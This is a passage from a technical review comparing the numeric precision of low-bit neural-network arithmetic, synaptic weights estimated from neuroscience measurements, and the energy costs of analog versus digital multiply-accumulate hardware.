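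This result assumes that the designer can choose the model's size freely. If the size is fixed, the best width rises as the training budget grows, because extra data can't make up for missing effective parameters. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend heavily on the model and the dataset. They simulated narrow arithmetic on ordinary hardware and rounded numbers only in the forward pass, which computes the network's prediction. They kept the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, at higher precision.

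### How better rounding moved the optimum

Within months, a better training method moved the best width to 4 bits. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 800 million parameters with both weights and activations at 1 to 8 bits. In their fits, a 4-bit model performs like a 16-bit model with 70% as many parameters, compared with 19% in the earlier law. The gap is large, although the setups differed and Kumar and colleagues also quantized the cache.

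Much of the improvement comes from how QuEST handles outliers. If one activation is 8 and its neighbours are close to 0, a scale wide enough for the 8 leaves few levels for the others. QuEST first applies a Hadamard transform, which replaces the numbers with their scaled sums and differences. For example, it turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which a few levels can represent well. Applying the same transform to the weights leaves the product unchanged. QuEST then chooses the scale with the smallest expected squared rounding error. During training, it discards weight corrections based on numbers that rounding changed a lot.

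Like Kumar and colleagues, Panferov and colleagues kept the backward pass in 16 bits, and the backward pass makes up about two-thirds of the compute for training. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, trained models with both passes in FP4. Their law treats narrow numbers in the forward pass as a loss of parameters and narrow numbers in the backward pass as a loss of data:

L = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

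If eff_D is 0.5, the model needs twice as much text to reach the same loss. Castro and colleagues combined this law with a compute measure they call "bit-wise ops", although it is linear in bit-width. Using FP4 in both passes therefore makes training twice as fast as in FP8, while using it only in the forward pass makes it 1.2 times as fast. They found that FP4 was better across a large range of model sizes and amounts of data, including those of popular models such as Llama 3. However, they fitted the law to models with 30 to 200 million parameters, so applying it to models the size of Llama 3 is a long extrapolation.

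Whether the penalty for 4 bits shrinks as models grow is still in dispute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, modelled the extra loss directly, using 268 training runs with rounding in the forward pass. With 4-bit weights and activations, they found

extra loss = 0.158 × D^0.0745 × (log₂ G)^0.778 / N^0.219

where G is the number of values that share a scale factor. A model with 594 million parameters, 100 billion training tokens and groups of 128 has an extra loss of about 0.06. More data increases the penalty, but more parameters reduce it by a larger amount. If both increase tenfold, it falls by 28%.

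Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue instead that part of the penalty never goes away. They add two constants to the law in *Quartet*, one for each pass, that depend on the number format but not on the size of the model or dataset. To show why, they use a single weight whose ideal value is 1/4 but which must round to 0 or 1. The better choice is 0, with a squared error of 1/16. Training keeps an unrounded copy of the weight and corrects it according to the error of the rounded version. While the rounded weight is 0, each correction pushes the copy up. Once the copy reaches 1/2, it rounds to 1, and the next correction pushes it down three times as far. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 indefinitely, so the average squared error is 3/16, three times what it would be if the weight stayed at 0. Smaller steps don't reduce this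 error because the rounded weight still jumps between 0 and 1.

Kim and colleagues predicted the loss of larger or longer runs with a mean squared error 1.6 to 11 times smaller than the *Quartet* law's, both on their own 375 runs and on a published set from *Quartet*. The constants in their law also change the best width. As the training budget grows, the other terms shrink but the constants don't, so a wider format's smaller constant eventually outweighs its slower speed. If FP4 training runs 3 times as fast as BF16 and FP8 training 1.8 times as fast, the law predicts that FP8 is better for the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations and for both passes above about 5 × 10²². The second threshold is roughly 250 times the compute of their longest runs, and their largest models had 0.9 billion parameters. The threshold also depends on the assumed speeds. Under product weighting, an FP4 operation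 would count as a quarter of an FP8 operation, rather than the 60% assumed here, and FP4 would remain the better choice up to larger budgets.

### Running a model in 4 bits or fewer

The easiest way to run a trained model (inference) in fewer bits is to round its weights after training, but narrow widths also do worst with this method. *QuIDE* (2026) reports that rounding ResNet-18 to 8 bits lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.76% to 69.36%, while rounding it to 4 bits lowered it to 0.18%, close to random guessing among a thousand categories. A small classifier of handwritten digits did not collapse at 4 bits, so the number of bits a network needs depends on how hard the task is. It also depends on the method, since Abdolrashidi and colleagues got 77.09% accuracy from a mostly 4-bit ResNet-50 by rounding its numbers during training.

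Rounding a language model's weights after training does more harm the longer the model has trained. In the fits by Kumar and colleagues, removing one bit from the weights multiplies the extra loss from rounding by about 5.4, and training on ten times as much text multiplies it by about 3.2. They suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding does more damage. Further training can therefore make a model worse after rounding.

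Models trained with rounding do much better at 4 bits, though certain layers still benefit from more precision. In the runs by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, one layer in each block had an input containing outliers, and that input was the largest source of error. Keeping it at 8 bits reduced the error from activations to about the same level as the error from weights. The speed gains are smaller than the fourfold reduction in width suggests. Panferov and colleagues measured their 800-million-parameter model on a graphics card, and the 4-bit version processed prompts 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the 16-bit one.

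Below 4 bits, results vary more. A ternary weight can be −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits. *PARQ* (2025) reports that a network with ternary weights came within about 0.1 percentage points of full-precision accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. On ImageNet, ternary weights reduced the accuracy of a small vision model called DeiT-Ti from 71.9% to about 61%, and 1-bit weights to about 52%.

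For language models, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) implies that extra parameters can make up for such narrow weights, since it uses an effective parameter count for them as well. In *pQuant* (2026), however, the gap between 1-bit or ternary models and a 16-bit model persisted as all of them grew. Adding small 8-bit branches nearly closed the gap at 1.3 billion parameters. The persistent gap fits the argument by Kim and colleagues that some of the error doesn't shrink with size, though 1.3 billion parameters is small for a language model.

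### Why learning needs more bits

Training changes each weight by a very small amount many thousands of times, and a narrow format can lose these changes to rounding. Suppose a weight of 1 should increase by 0.001 at each of a thousand steps. In BF16, the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so 1.001 rounds back to 1 and the weight never changes. The same happens in FP4, where the next value is 1.5. In FP32, the next value is about 1.0000001, and the weight reaches 2. A finished model doesn't have this problem because its weights no longer change.

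Stochastic rounding partly remedies this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. In the BF16 example, 1.001 would round up about 13% of the time. This adds noise but removes the bias. Researchers now use the technique on the numbers in the backward pass, while accumulating the weights in a wider format.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a language model trained this way. Most of its matrix multiplications used NVFP4, NVIDIA's block-scaled FP4 format. The training software kept the working weights in BF16 and used FP32 for the main copy of the weights, the running averages that determine the size of each update, and the summing of corrections. Training was about 20% faster than in BF16.

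Those wide numbers use a lot of memory but add very little to a bit-operation count. The model processed about 6.3 million tokens between updates, and each token requires at least three multiplications per weight, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each weight was therefore used in about 19 million multiplications for every 32-bit update. In a system that updated its weights after every example, the updates would make up a larger share of the count.

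The multiplications in the backward pass tolerate narrow numbers well. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 430 million parameters, using NVFP4 only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.3% to 0.7%, while using it only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.9% to 1.2%. Learning therefore needs extra bits mainly to store and add up the weight changes, rather than to calculate them.

Large models can still need wider multiplications in some layers. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters using NVFP4 in every layer, and training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. When they instead kept the last 15% of the network in BF16 and trained on a trillion tokens, the final loss was less than 1.2% above that of a full BF16 run. For a second model, with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are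 active at a time, the gap was less than 0.81%. The ranking of training recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, which is far more than the longest runs used for the scaling laws by Kumar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues.

Not every model needs such exceptions. *Dory1.0-4B* used NVFP4 in its first and last layers too, for 4.5 trillion tokens. But training then switched to BF16, at almost exactly the point where the updates began to get smaller. The gap to BF16 also widened during this last phase in both of Agrusa and colleagues' models, so 4-bit training seems to be weakest when updates are small.

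Loss changes slowly with model size, so a 1.2% gap in loss corresponds to losing about 30% of an 8-billion-parameter model's parameters, based on the constants that Chen, Zhang and colleagues fitted for full-precision models. This conversion is rough because those constants come from much smaller models trained on different text.

The exceptions also account for much of the weighted compute. If every layer does the same number of multiplications, the 15% in BF16 contribute 41% of the total under linear weighting and 74% under product weighting. Counting the whole network as 4-bit would understate its compute by a factor of 1.5 under linear weighting and 3.3 under product weighting.

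### Where capability per bit-operation peaks

Capability per unit of compute at each width is the effective share of parameters divided by the weighted compute of an operation. The table gives this ratio relative to 16 bits, using the fits from *QuEST*. Panferov and colleagues made the linear comparison themselves. The BOP column assumes sums of 576 products, as in the earlier example layer.

| Width of weights and activations | Effective share of parameters | Per unit of compute, linear weighting | Per unit of compute, BOPs with additions | Per unit of compute, product weighting |
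|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 bits | 1.02 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 bits | 0.70 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| 3 bits | 0.43 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 2 bits | 0.16 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| 1 bit | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 causes no measurable loss in the network's capability, so the entire saving in compute is a gain. Further reductions continue to help down to 3 or 4 bits, where the loss of effective parameters starts to outweigh the saving. These figures are for inference with models trained on so much text that their size is what limits them. They also assume that every layer uses the same bit-width.

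The position of the peak depends on the training method at least as much as on the weighting. With the older fits by Kumar and colleagues, 8 bits is better than 4 by a factor of 2.2 under linear weighting and slightly better under product weighting. With the fits from *QuEST*, 4 bits is better than 8 by a factor of 1.4 under linear weighting and 2.7 under product weighting. An easier task should move the peak towards fewer bits, as the digit classifier suggests, and rounding after training moves it towards more.

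The choice of weighting matters most at 1 bit. Under product weighting, a 1-bit network gets five times as much out of each unit of compute as a 16-bit network. When the count also includes additions, the 1-bit network gets only half as much as the 16-bit one, because almost all of its remaining work is addition.

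## How many bits does a synaptic event involve?

A synapse has no number format, so any bit-width we give it must come from measurements of how precisely the brain controls the quantities involved. Neuroscientists express four such quantities in bits, and comparisons with computers often confuse them.

| Quantity | Counterpart in a multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|
| Bits stored in a synaptic weight | Width of the weight |
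| Bits carried by the incoming signal | Width of the activation |
| Resolution of the voltage that sums the inputs | Width of the accumulator |
| Information a neuron transmits per second | None |

### Equivalent bits

A voltage can take any value within its range, but noise makes nearby values impossible to tell apart. Its equivalent number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable levels. Suppose a neuron's voltage varies over 20 millivolts and noise blurs it by 0.2 millivolts. Levels spaced 0.2 millivolts apart give 100 distinguishable levels, or about 6.6 bits. Doubling the noise halves the number of levels, which removes one bit.

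Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch's figure of 6 to 7 bits for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Koch argued that the resolution of any single variable in a neuron probably doesn't exceed 100 times the noise, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

The result also depends on how often we accept mistaking one level for its neighbour. If a lower error rate required the levels in the example to be four times as far apart, only 25 would fit, or 4.6 bits. Estimates that differ by a bit or two may therefore use the same noise level and differ only in the allowed error rate.

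### Measuring the precision of a synapse

The best-known estimate for synaptic weights comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). Many synapses sit on spines, which are tiny protrusions from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so head volume is a convenient proxy for the weight.

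An axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and share the same receiving cell, so if activity determines a synapse's size, the two should end up the same size. Any difference in size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic weights.

Bartol and colleagues looked for such pairs in electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. A block of rat tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres contained 287 complete spines and ten usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the two volumes by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV). The median CV was 0.083, and pairs of small spines matched as closely as pairs of large ones. When the two synapses were on different dendrites, the median CV was 0.39.

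The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Because the error was proportional to size, Bartol and colleagues spaced the distinguishable sizes by a constant ratio:

number of sizes = ln(60) / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26.3

The 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that contain 69% of a bell curve, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size is about 17% larger than the one below it, and 26.3 sizes correspond to 4.7 bits. A threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, and 95% would give about 14 sizes and 3.9 bits. Bartol and colleagues call 4.7 bits a minimum because errors in measuring the volumes would make the pairs look less alike than they are.

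These 4.7 bits could correspond to a multiplier input of 3, 5 or 9 bits, depending on the number format and whether the exponent is counted. Sizes separated by a constant ratio resemble floating-point numbers. A 60-fold range is about six doublings, with four or five distinguishable sizes in each. A format with three exponent bits and two stored fraction bits has four values per doubling. It takes 5 bits to store, but its significand is only 3 bits wide. An integer format with steps as fine as those between the smallest spines would need about 350 levels, or 8.5 bits, which rounds up to 9.

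### Later measurements in the hippocampus

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the original block of tissue. They sorted 288 spine heads into bins whose width matched the typical difference within a pair, and found that 24 bins contained at least one spine, with a standard error of 5.4. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would store 4.59 bits. Because some sizes are more common than others, the figure is 4.1 bits.

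The new method is less sensitive to extreme values. An earlier study had found an unusually large spine in the same brain region. Adding it to the data raises the number of sizes from 26 to 39 under the old method, but only from 24 to 25 under the new one. Both analyses still depend on very few pairs, with ten in the later one.

Samavat and colleagues also report a median CV of 0.12 instead of 0.083. Most of the increase probably comes from using a different formula for the standard deviation. For two spines with volumes of 100 and 118, dividing the sum of squared deviations by two gives a CV of 0.083. Samavat and colleagues divide by one, which is the usual estimate from a sample and gives 0.117. Using 0.12 in the 2015 formula would give about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

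Results from the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, raise a more serious problem. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) used the 2015 method there. In untreated tissue, the median CV was 0.46, which gave 6.5 sizes and 2.7 bits. After electrical stimulation induced long-term potentiation (a strengthening of synapses), the CV was 0.26 and the range of sizes was wider, which gave 12.9 sizes and 3.7 bits.

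However, randomly chosen spines in the untreated tissue also had a median CV of 0.46. Synapses with a shared history were therefore no more alike than unrelated ones, yet the formula still gives 2.7 bits for each. Similarly, synapses on different dendrites in the 2015 data had a CV of 0.39, for which the formula gives seven sizes, or 2.8 bits. The formula counts how many sizes fit into the range, so it would give a positive answer even if activity had no effect on size. The evidence that activity sets the weight precisely is the difference between 2.8 and 4.7 bits, rather than the 4.7-bit figure itself.

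With the newer binning method, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports five sizes and 2 bits for the untreated dentate gyrus. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports 3 bits half an hour after stimulation and 2.7 bits after two hours. Precision therefore seems to vary between brain regions and over time, although the differences are uncertain because the number of pairs is small. In the 2018 data, the change in CV after stimulation was not statistically significant.

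Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine sizes from several mammals, including humans, and compared the variation in size with the random molecular fluctuations within a spine. They calculated that volume and surface area could hold between 2.3 and 3.5 bits. Spine length could hold between 4 and 5 bits, but it is probably a weaker indicator of synaptic weight, since Bartol and colleagues found that spine neck length did not match well within pairs. This method measures how many states the sizes could represent. Like the 2015 formula, it can't show that the brain uses those states to store anything.

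### Evidence for about one bit

*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) used far more data, from 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. Exactly two synapses connected each of 160 pairs of those neurons. The spine volumes fitted a model with two states, small and large, plus continuous variation around each. The average large spine had about four and a half times the volume of the average small one.

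The two synapses in a pair tended to be in the same state, but the continuous variation in one was unrelated to that in the other. If a shared history determines only whether a synapse is small or large, its weight holds about 1 bit and the remaining variation in its size is noise. Even that bit is unreliable, since 18% of pairs in the fitted model have one synapse in each state. Knowing the state of one synapse therefore gives only about 0.3 bits of information about the state of the other.

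Dorkenwald and colleagues call their argument for two-state switches tentative. The two peaks disappeared when they included synapses from axons whose cell type they couldn't identify, perhaps because distributions differ between cell types. The synapses in each of their pairs were also much farther apart than those in the hippocampal pairs, with a median distance of 46 micrometres rather than a few. They suggest that signals local to one stretch of dendrite might cause some of the continuous variation. Only neighbouring synapses would share those signals, which could explain part of the disagreement with Bartol and colleagues.

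| Source | Synapses | Distinguishable sizes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat hippocampus, area CA1 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Same tissue | 24 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| Bromer and colleagues, untreated | Rat dentate gyrus | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Bromer and colleagues, stimulated | Rat dentate gyrus | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Karbowski and Urban | Several mammals | 5 to 11 | 2.3 to 3.5 |
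| Dorkenwald and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex, one cell type | 2 | about 1 |

Carlsmith collected other low estimates. Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli wrote that a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths, though they also cited experiments in which strength changed gradually. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cited work suggesting 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits per synapse.

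Some of these low figures are storage capacities, not operand widths. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the number of states a synapse can have from the amount of information a network can store and reliably retrieve. For example, if a thousand two-state synapses together store patterns worth 250 bits, the capacity is 0.25 bits per synapse, but each weight still needs a 1-bit operand. Capacity can be well below the width of the weights because retrieval is imperfect and each pattern is stored across many synapses. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) develops a way to calculate how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups in a model network carry about the stored data. Such a calculation could measure how much a network stores, but it would not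 determine the operand width its arithmetic needs.

### The incoming signal

A spike is a 1-bit signal, so multiplying a 5-bit weight by it takes only five AND gates. A program that does nothing until a spike arrives doesn't need the gates, because the signal is always 1 when the program runs.

Many neuroscientists think that neurons also convey graded values through their firing rates, which would make a rate the natural counterpart of an activation. But conveying a rate takes several spikes. Suppose a count of 0 to 15 spikes represents a 4-bit number. If the count is 5 and the weight is 3, the receiving cell adds 3 five times to get 15, so it does one 4-bit multiplication over five synaptic events. If all sixteen counts are equally common, a multiplication takes 7.5 events on average. Treating each event as an operation on a 4-bit signal would therefore count the same multiplication several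 times.

Irregular firing makes rate coding much less efficient. If spikes arrive at random, their count varies by about the square root of its average. For a receiver to tell 16 levels apart at roughly the 69% threshold, the counts must then go up to about 256, which would take more than two seconds at 100 spikes per second.

Timing can increase the information each spike carries, up to 4 bits if the spike can arrive in any of sixteen one-millisecond slots. The receiving cell still adds one weight, but the timing determines which other inputs that weight combines with. Simulating this requires finer time steps or a more detailed model of the response, but it doesn't require a wider multiplication. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that reproducing the 20-millisecond response to each spike takes 40 FLOPs. Such an estimate raises the number of operations per synaptic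 event but doesn't specify their bit-width.

### Unreliable release

When a spike arrives, a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter. The probability of release ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9 across synapses. A synapse with a probability of 0.2 fails to respond to four out of five spikes on average, so we can infer little about its weight from a single response.

Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it would take to average out this randomness. With n spikes and a release probability p, the coefficient of variation of the number of releases is √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing it to 0.083 takes the following number of spikes:

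| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

These are minimum times because they leave out every other source of noise. They are long for perceiving or deciding something but plausible for learning. CaMKII, an enzyme involved in changing synapses, integrates calcium signals over minutes to hours, and Bartol and colleagues suggest that it may do the averaging. The stored weight can therefore be much more precise than its effect on any one event.

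A single synaptic event is unlikely to convey anything close to 4.7 bits about the synapse's weight. If a synapse is equally likely to have a release probability of 0.1 or 0.9, observing whether it releases neurotransmitter after one spike gives about 0.53 bits of information about which probability it has. The size of the response, when there is one, adds some more.

The closest digital counterpart to probabilistic release is stochastic rounding. A synapse that releases neurotransmitter 20% of the time delivers 0 or 1, averaging 0.2. A computer could imitate this by storing 0.2 in about 5 bits, comparing that value with a random number and adding the 1-bit result. The weight would be 5 bits wide in memory and 1 bit wide in the addition, much as some language models store weights at one width and multiply them at another.

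It is unclear whether a simulation needs this randomness. Bartol and colleagues suggest that the randomness could save energy, help the brain sample from a range of possibilities, or keep the brain from fitting its experience too closely. Carlsmith thinks reproducing it would add little computation, and most neural network models leave it out. A model without it would have to use the average response, and so would again need the full bit-width of the stored weight.

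### The voltage that sums the inputs

If a neuron has 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second, and each response lasts 20 milliseconds, about 200 responses overlap at any moment. A digital accumulator could need 13 bits to add 200 unsigned 5-bit integers exactly. By Koch's argument, the membrane voltage can carry only 6 or 7 bits, because the lowest-order bits of the sum are lost in noise.

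Unreliable release may make the voltage even coarser. If every synapse in the example has a release probability of 0.2, 200 spikes cause 40 releases on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7. With levels two standard deviations apart, the cell could distinguish only about seven amounts of input between 0 and 200 spikes, or roughly 3 bits. This estimate assumes that all the synapses are equally strong, but it shows that the inputs rather than the membrane can limit precision. Ion channels that open and close at random add more noise, and Manwani, Steinmetz and Koch argue that membrane noise ultimately limits how well neurons can transmit and process information.

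A neuron's accumulator therefore seems to be at most slightly wider than its weights. That matters because wide accumulators account for most of the bit-operations in narrow digital arithmetic. The 8 bits that Carlsmith considered adequate for a synaptic event would cover both Koch's figure for the voltage and all the equivalent-bit estimates for the weight.

### Information per second

Neuroscientists also measure how many bits per second a neuron transmits. In their 2021 analysis of the human cortex's energy budget, William Levy and Victoria Calvert treat a neuron's computation as the information that the intervals between its spikes carry about its combined input. The result is in bits per second per neuron, which is easy to mistake for bit-operations per second.

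The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 outgoing synapses and can fire at most once per millisecond, with each millisecond independent of the others. The information in its output is then at most the following:

| Spikes per second | Information, bits per second | Synaptic events per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 469 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
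| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A neuron that fired every millisecond would transmit no information, because its output would be predictable, but its synapses would still handle a million events per second. Real neurons can't sustain that rate. Similarly, a chip that repeatedly multiplies the same two numbers produces no new information but still does all the multiplications.

Even at one spike per second, a neuron's information rate differs greatly from its operation count. The neuron sends the same 11 bits to all 1,000 synapses, so the information rate includes those bits only once, but the operation count includes the work each synapse does to apply its own weight. Freitas got his estimate of 10¹² FLOP/s by dividing bits per second by a computer's word length, which doesn't convert an information rate into an operation count. His 10¹⁴ bits per second was a count of synaptic events, so dividing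 it by 64 treats 64 separate additions, each with its own weight, as a single operation.

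## What does an operation of a given precision cost in analog hardware and in principle?

The size of a digital multiplier grows with the square of operand width because it spreads each n-bit number over n wires and has to pair every wire of one operand with every wire of the other. An analog circuit can hold an entire number on one wire, as a voltage or a current, and multiply using Ohm's law. For example, 0.2 volts across a conductance of 3 microsiemens produces a current of 0.6 microamperes, which is the product. Joining several such wires adds their currents, so a junction acts as an accumulator. Neither the multiplication nor the addition needs more components when the numbers become more precise.

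Neurons resemble this circuit more than they resemble a digital multiplier. An open ion channel acts as a conductance, the current through it depends on the voltage across the membrane, and the currents from many synapses add up in the receiving cell. Synapses don't multiply pairs of digits, so there is no reason to expect the energy of a synaptic event to grow with the square of its precision in bits. Analog hardware still needs more energy for a more precise signal, because the noise must be smaller relative to the signal. That energy is small at low precision but eventually grows much faster than the square of the number of bits.

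### The two cost curves

According to Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes four to eight transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. The analog advantage shrinks as precision increases, because the resources a digital circuit needs grow polynomially with the number of bits (as n² for a multiplier), while those an analog circuit needs grow polynomially with the signal-to-noise ratio. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels the analog circuit has to distinguish, so the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of bits.

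If a circuit represents a number by counting electrons, the count varies randomly in the same way as a count of irregular spikes. Halving the relative variation from 10% to 5% requires counting 400 electrons instead of 100. Each additional bit of precision therefore takes four times as many electrons and about four times as much energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the energy of an analog signal by about 256, while the energy of a digital multiplier rises only fourfold.

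Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, calculated the precision at which digital addition becomes more efficient than analog addition inside a yeast cell, where the number of protein molecules can represent a value. An analog adder needs two genes that make the same protein, whatever the precision. A digital adder for n-bit numbers needs 17n − 7 separate protein signals, or 129 at 8 bits, and each has to be clearly high or clearly low. If the digital adder uses 20,000 molecules for a 1 and 100 for a 0, the analog adder uses less energy up to nearly 10 bits and fewer molecules up to nearly 8. At the precision where the two use equal energy, a single adder would use almost the cell's entire energy budget.

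The crossing point depends heavily on such assumptions. If 2,000 molecules were enough for a 1, digital addition would use about a tenth of the energy and overtake analog near 7 bits, though it would make more errors. In electronics, the main obstacle to analog precision is often mismatch, the small differences between transistors made to the same design. Floating-gate transistors hold a trapped charge that engineers can adjust after manufacture. *Starting Framework for Analog Numerical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Computing* (2017) describes how this adjustment corrects for mismatch and leaves thermal noise as the main limit. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, expects analog circuits in neural-network chips to have difficulty competing with digital ones above 6 to 7 bits.

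| Source | Hardware | Crossing point | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpeshkar | Addition in yeast, energy | about 10 bits | 20,000 molecules for a 1 |
| Sarpeshkar | Addition in yeast, energy | about 7 bits | 2,000 molecules for a 1 |
| *Starting Framework for Analog Numerical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Computing* | Conventional analog circuits | 5 to 8 bits | Mismatch limits precision |
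| *Starting Framework for Analog Numerical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Computing* | Floating-gate circuits | 10 to 14 bits | Thermal noise limits precision |
| Murmann | Neural-network arrays | 6 to 7 bits | Results return to digital form |

A system can also combine the two. Sarpeshkar concluded in 1998 that the most efficient design spreads information over many wires, each with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio, and that the brain probably works this way. Under the fourfold rule, one 16-bit analog signal needs about 17 million times as many electrons as one 4-bit signal. Four 4-bit signals can together hold 16 bits with only four times as many electrons as one 4-bit signal. An experimental chip from his group adds 16-bit numbers with four interacting 4-bit analog units.

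When numbers are split into lower-precision pieces, the work needed to multiply them again grows with the square of the bit-width, even in analog hardware. A 16-bit multiplication, for example, still takes sixteen 4-bit ones. This quadratic scaling could therefore apply to a brain that combined several imprecise signals into one precise number, although it wouldn't apply to a single synapse.

### Energies of analog accelerators

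Murmann modelled an analog array in which each unit multiplies a stored weight by an incoming activation, and a shared wire collects the products as electric charge. A converter at the end of the wire turns the total into a binary number. In the main example, 1,152 units share one converter, enough for a 3×3 filter with 128 input channels. The parameters for a 28-nanometre process give the following energies per MAC, in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule):

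| Operand width | Multiplication | Share of the converter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 bits | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 bits | 6.1 | 5.1 | 11.2 |
| 8 bits | 10.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| 10 bits | 17.0 | 1,050 | 1,067 |

This table shows both growth rules. Each unit multiplies with a grid of one-bit AND gates, so the energy for multiplication grows with the square of operand width, as in a digital circuit. The addition is analog, and the converter that reads the sum has to overcome thermal noise. With these parameters, the noise-limited part of the converter's energy is 4ⁿ attojoules (thousandths of a femtojoule) per MAC, which is negligible at 4 bits but dominates at 8.

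The arithmetic for a 16-bit digital MAC takes about 75 femtojoules in the same process. If that energy fell with the square of the bit-width, it would be about 19 femtojoules at 8 bits, 11 at 6 and 5 at 4. The analog and digital energy curves would then cross at about 6 bits, and the analog advantage at 4 bits would be small. Most of the benefit of analog hardware would have to come from avoiding memory accesses, which raise the total for a complete digital design to about 150 to 200 femtojoules per 8-bit MAC.

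Test chips of the time had similar energies. One-bit analog designs used about 4 femtojoules per MAC or less, including memory access, but digital chips with a similar layout came close. A 4-bit analog chip in a newer 7-nanometre process reached 351 trillion operations per second per watt, or 5.7 femtojoules per MAC, with a very small array. Another design, a 64-by-64 array, was about 4.5 times less efficient when its designers counted access to external buffers.

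An SRAM-based chip that Murmann discusses handles wider numbers by feeding in the activation one bit at a time and spreading the bits of each weight over several columns. Its energy per MAC grows in proportion to the width of each operand, so an 8-bit by 8-bit MAC takes 64 times the energy of a 1-bit one. Product weighting describes this chip well, even though it adds in analog form, because it only multiplies single bits.

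Memory cells that act as adjustable resistors can multiply directly using Ohm's law. In *An Ultra-Low Energy Internally Analog, Externally Digital Vector-Matrix Multiplier*, Mahmoodi and Strukov propose a design that uses flash memory cells to multiply at low to medium precision. Resistors can use more energy than digital circuits, though. In an example from Murmann, applying half a volt across 10,000 ohms for 10 nanoseconds uses 250 femtojoules, more than a complete digital 8-bit MAC. Much higher resistances might eventually reduce this to about 0.1 femtojoules per operation, but such resistors are hard to manufacture consistently.

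### Charge carriers in a synapse

Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, has applied similar reasoning to synapses. He treats an analog signal as N charge carriers, such as ions, each of which either crosses an energy barrier correctly or makes an error. His formula for the equivalent bits starts from the base-2 logarithm of N and subtracts the uncertainty caused by the errors:

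β ≈ log₂(N) − ½ log₂(2πe × N × p(1 − p))

Here β is the number of equivalent bits and p is the probability that one carrier makes an error. At about 70 millivolts, roughly the voltage across a resting neuron's membrane, Cannell puts p at 0.06. The product 2πe × p(1 − p) is then about 0.96, so replacing it with 1 changes very little. The formula becomes β ≈ ½ log₂(N), or

N ≈ 2^(2β)

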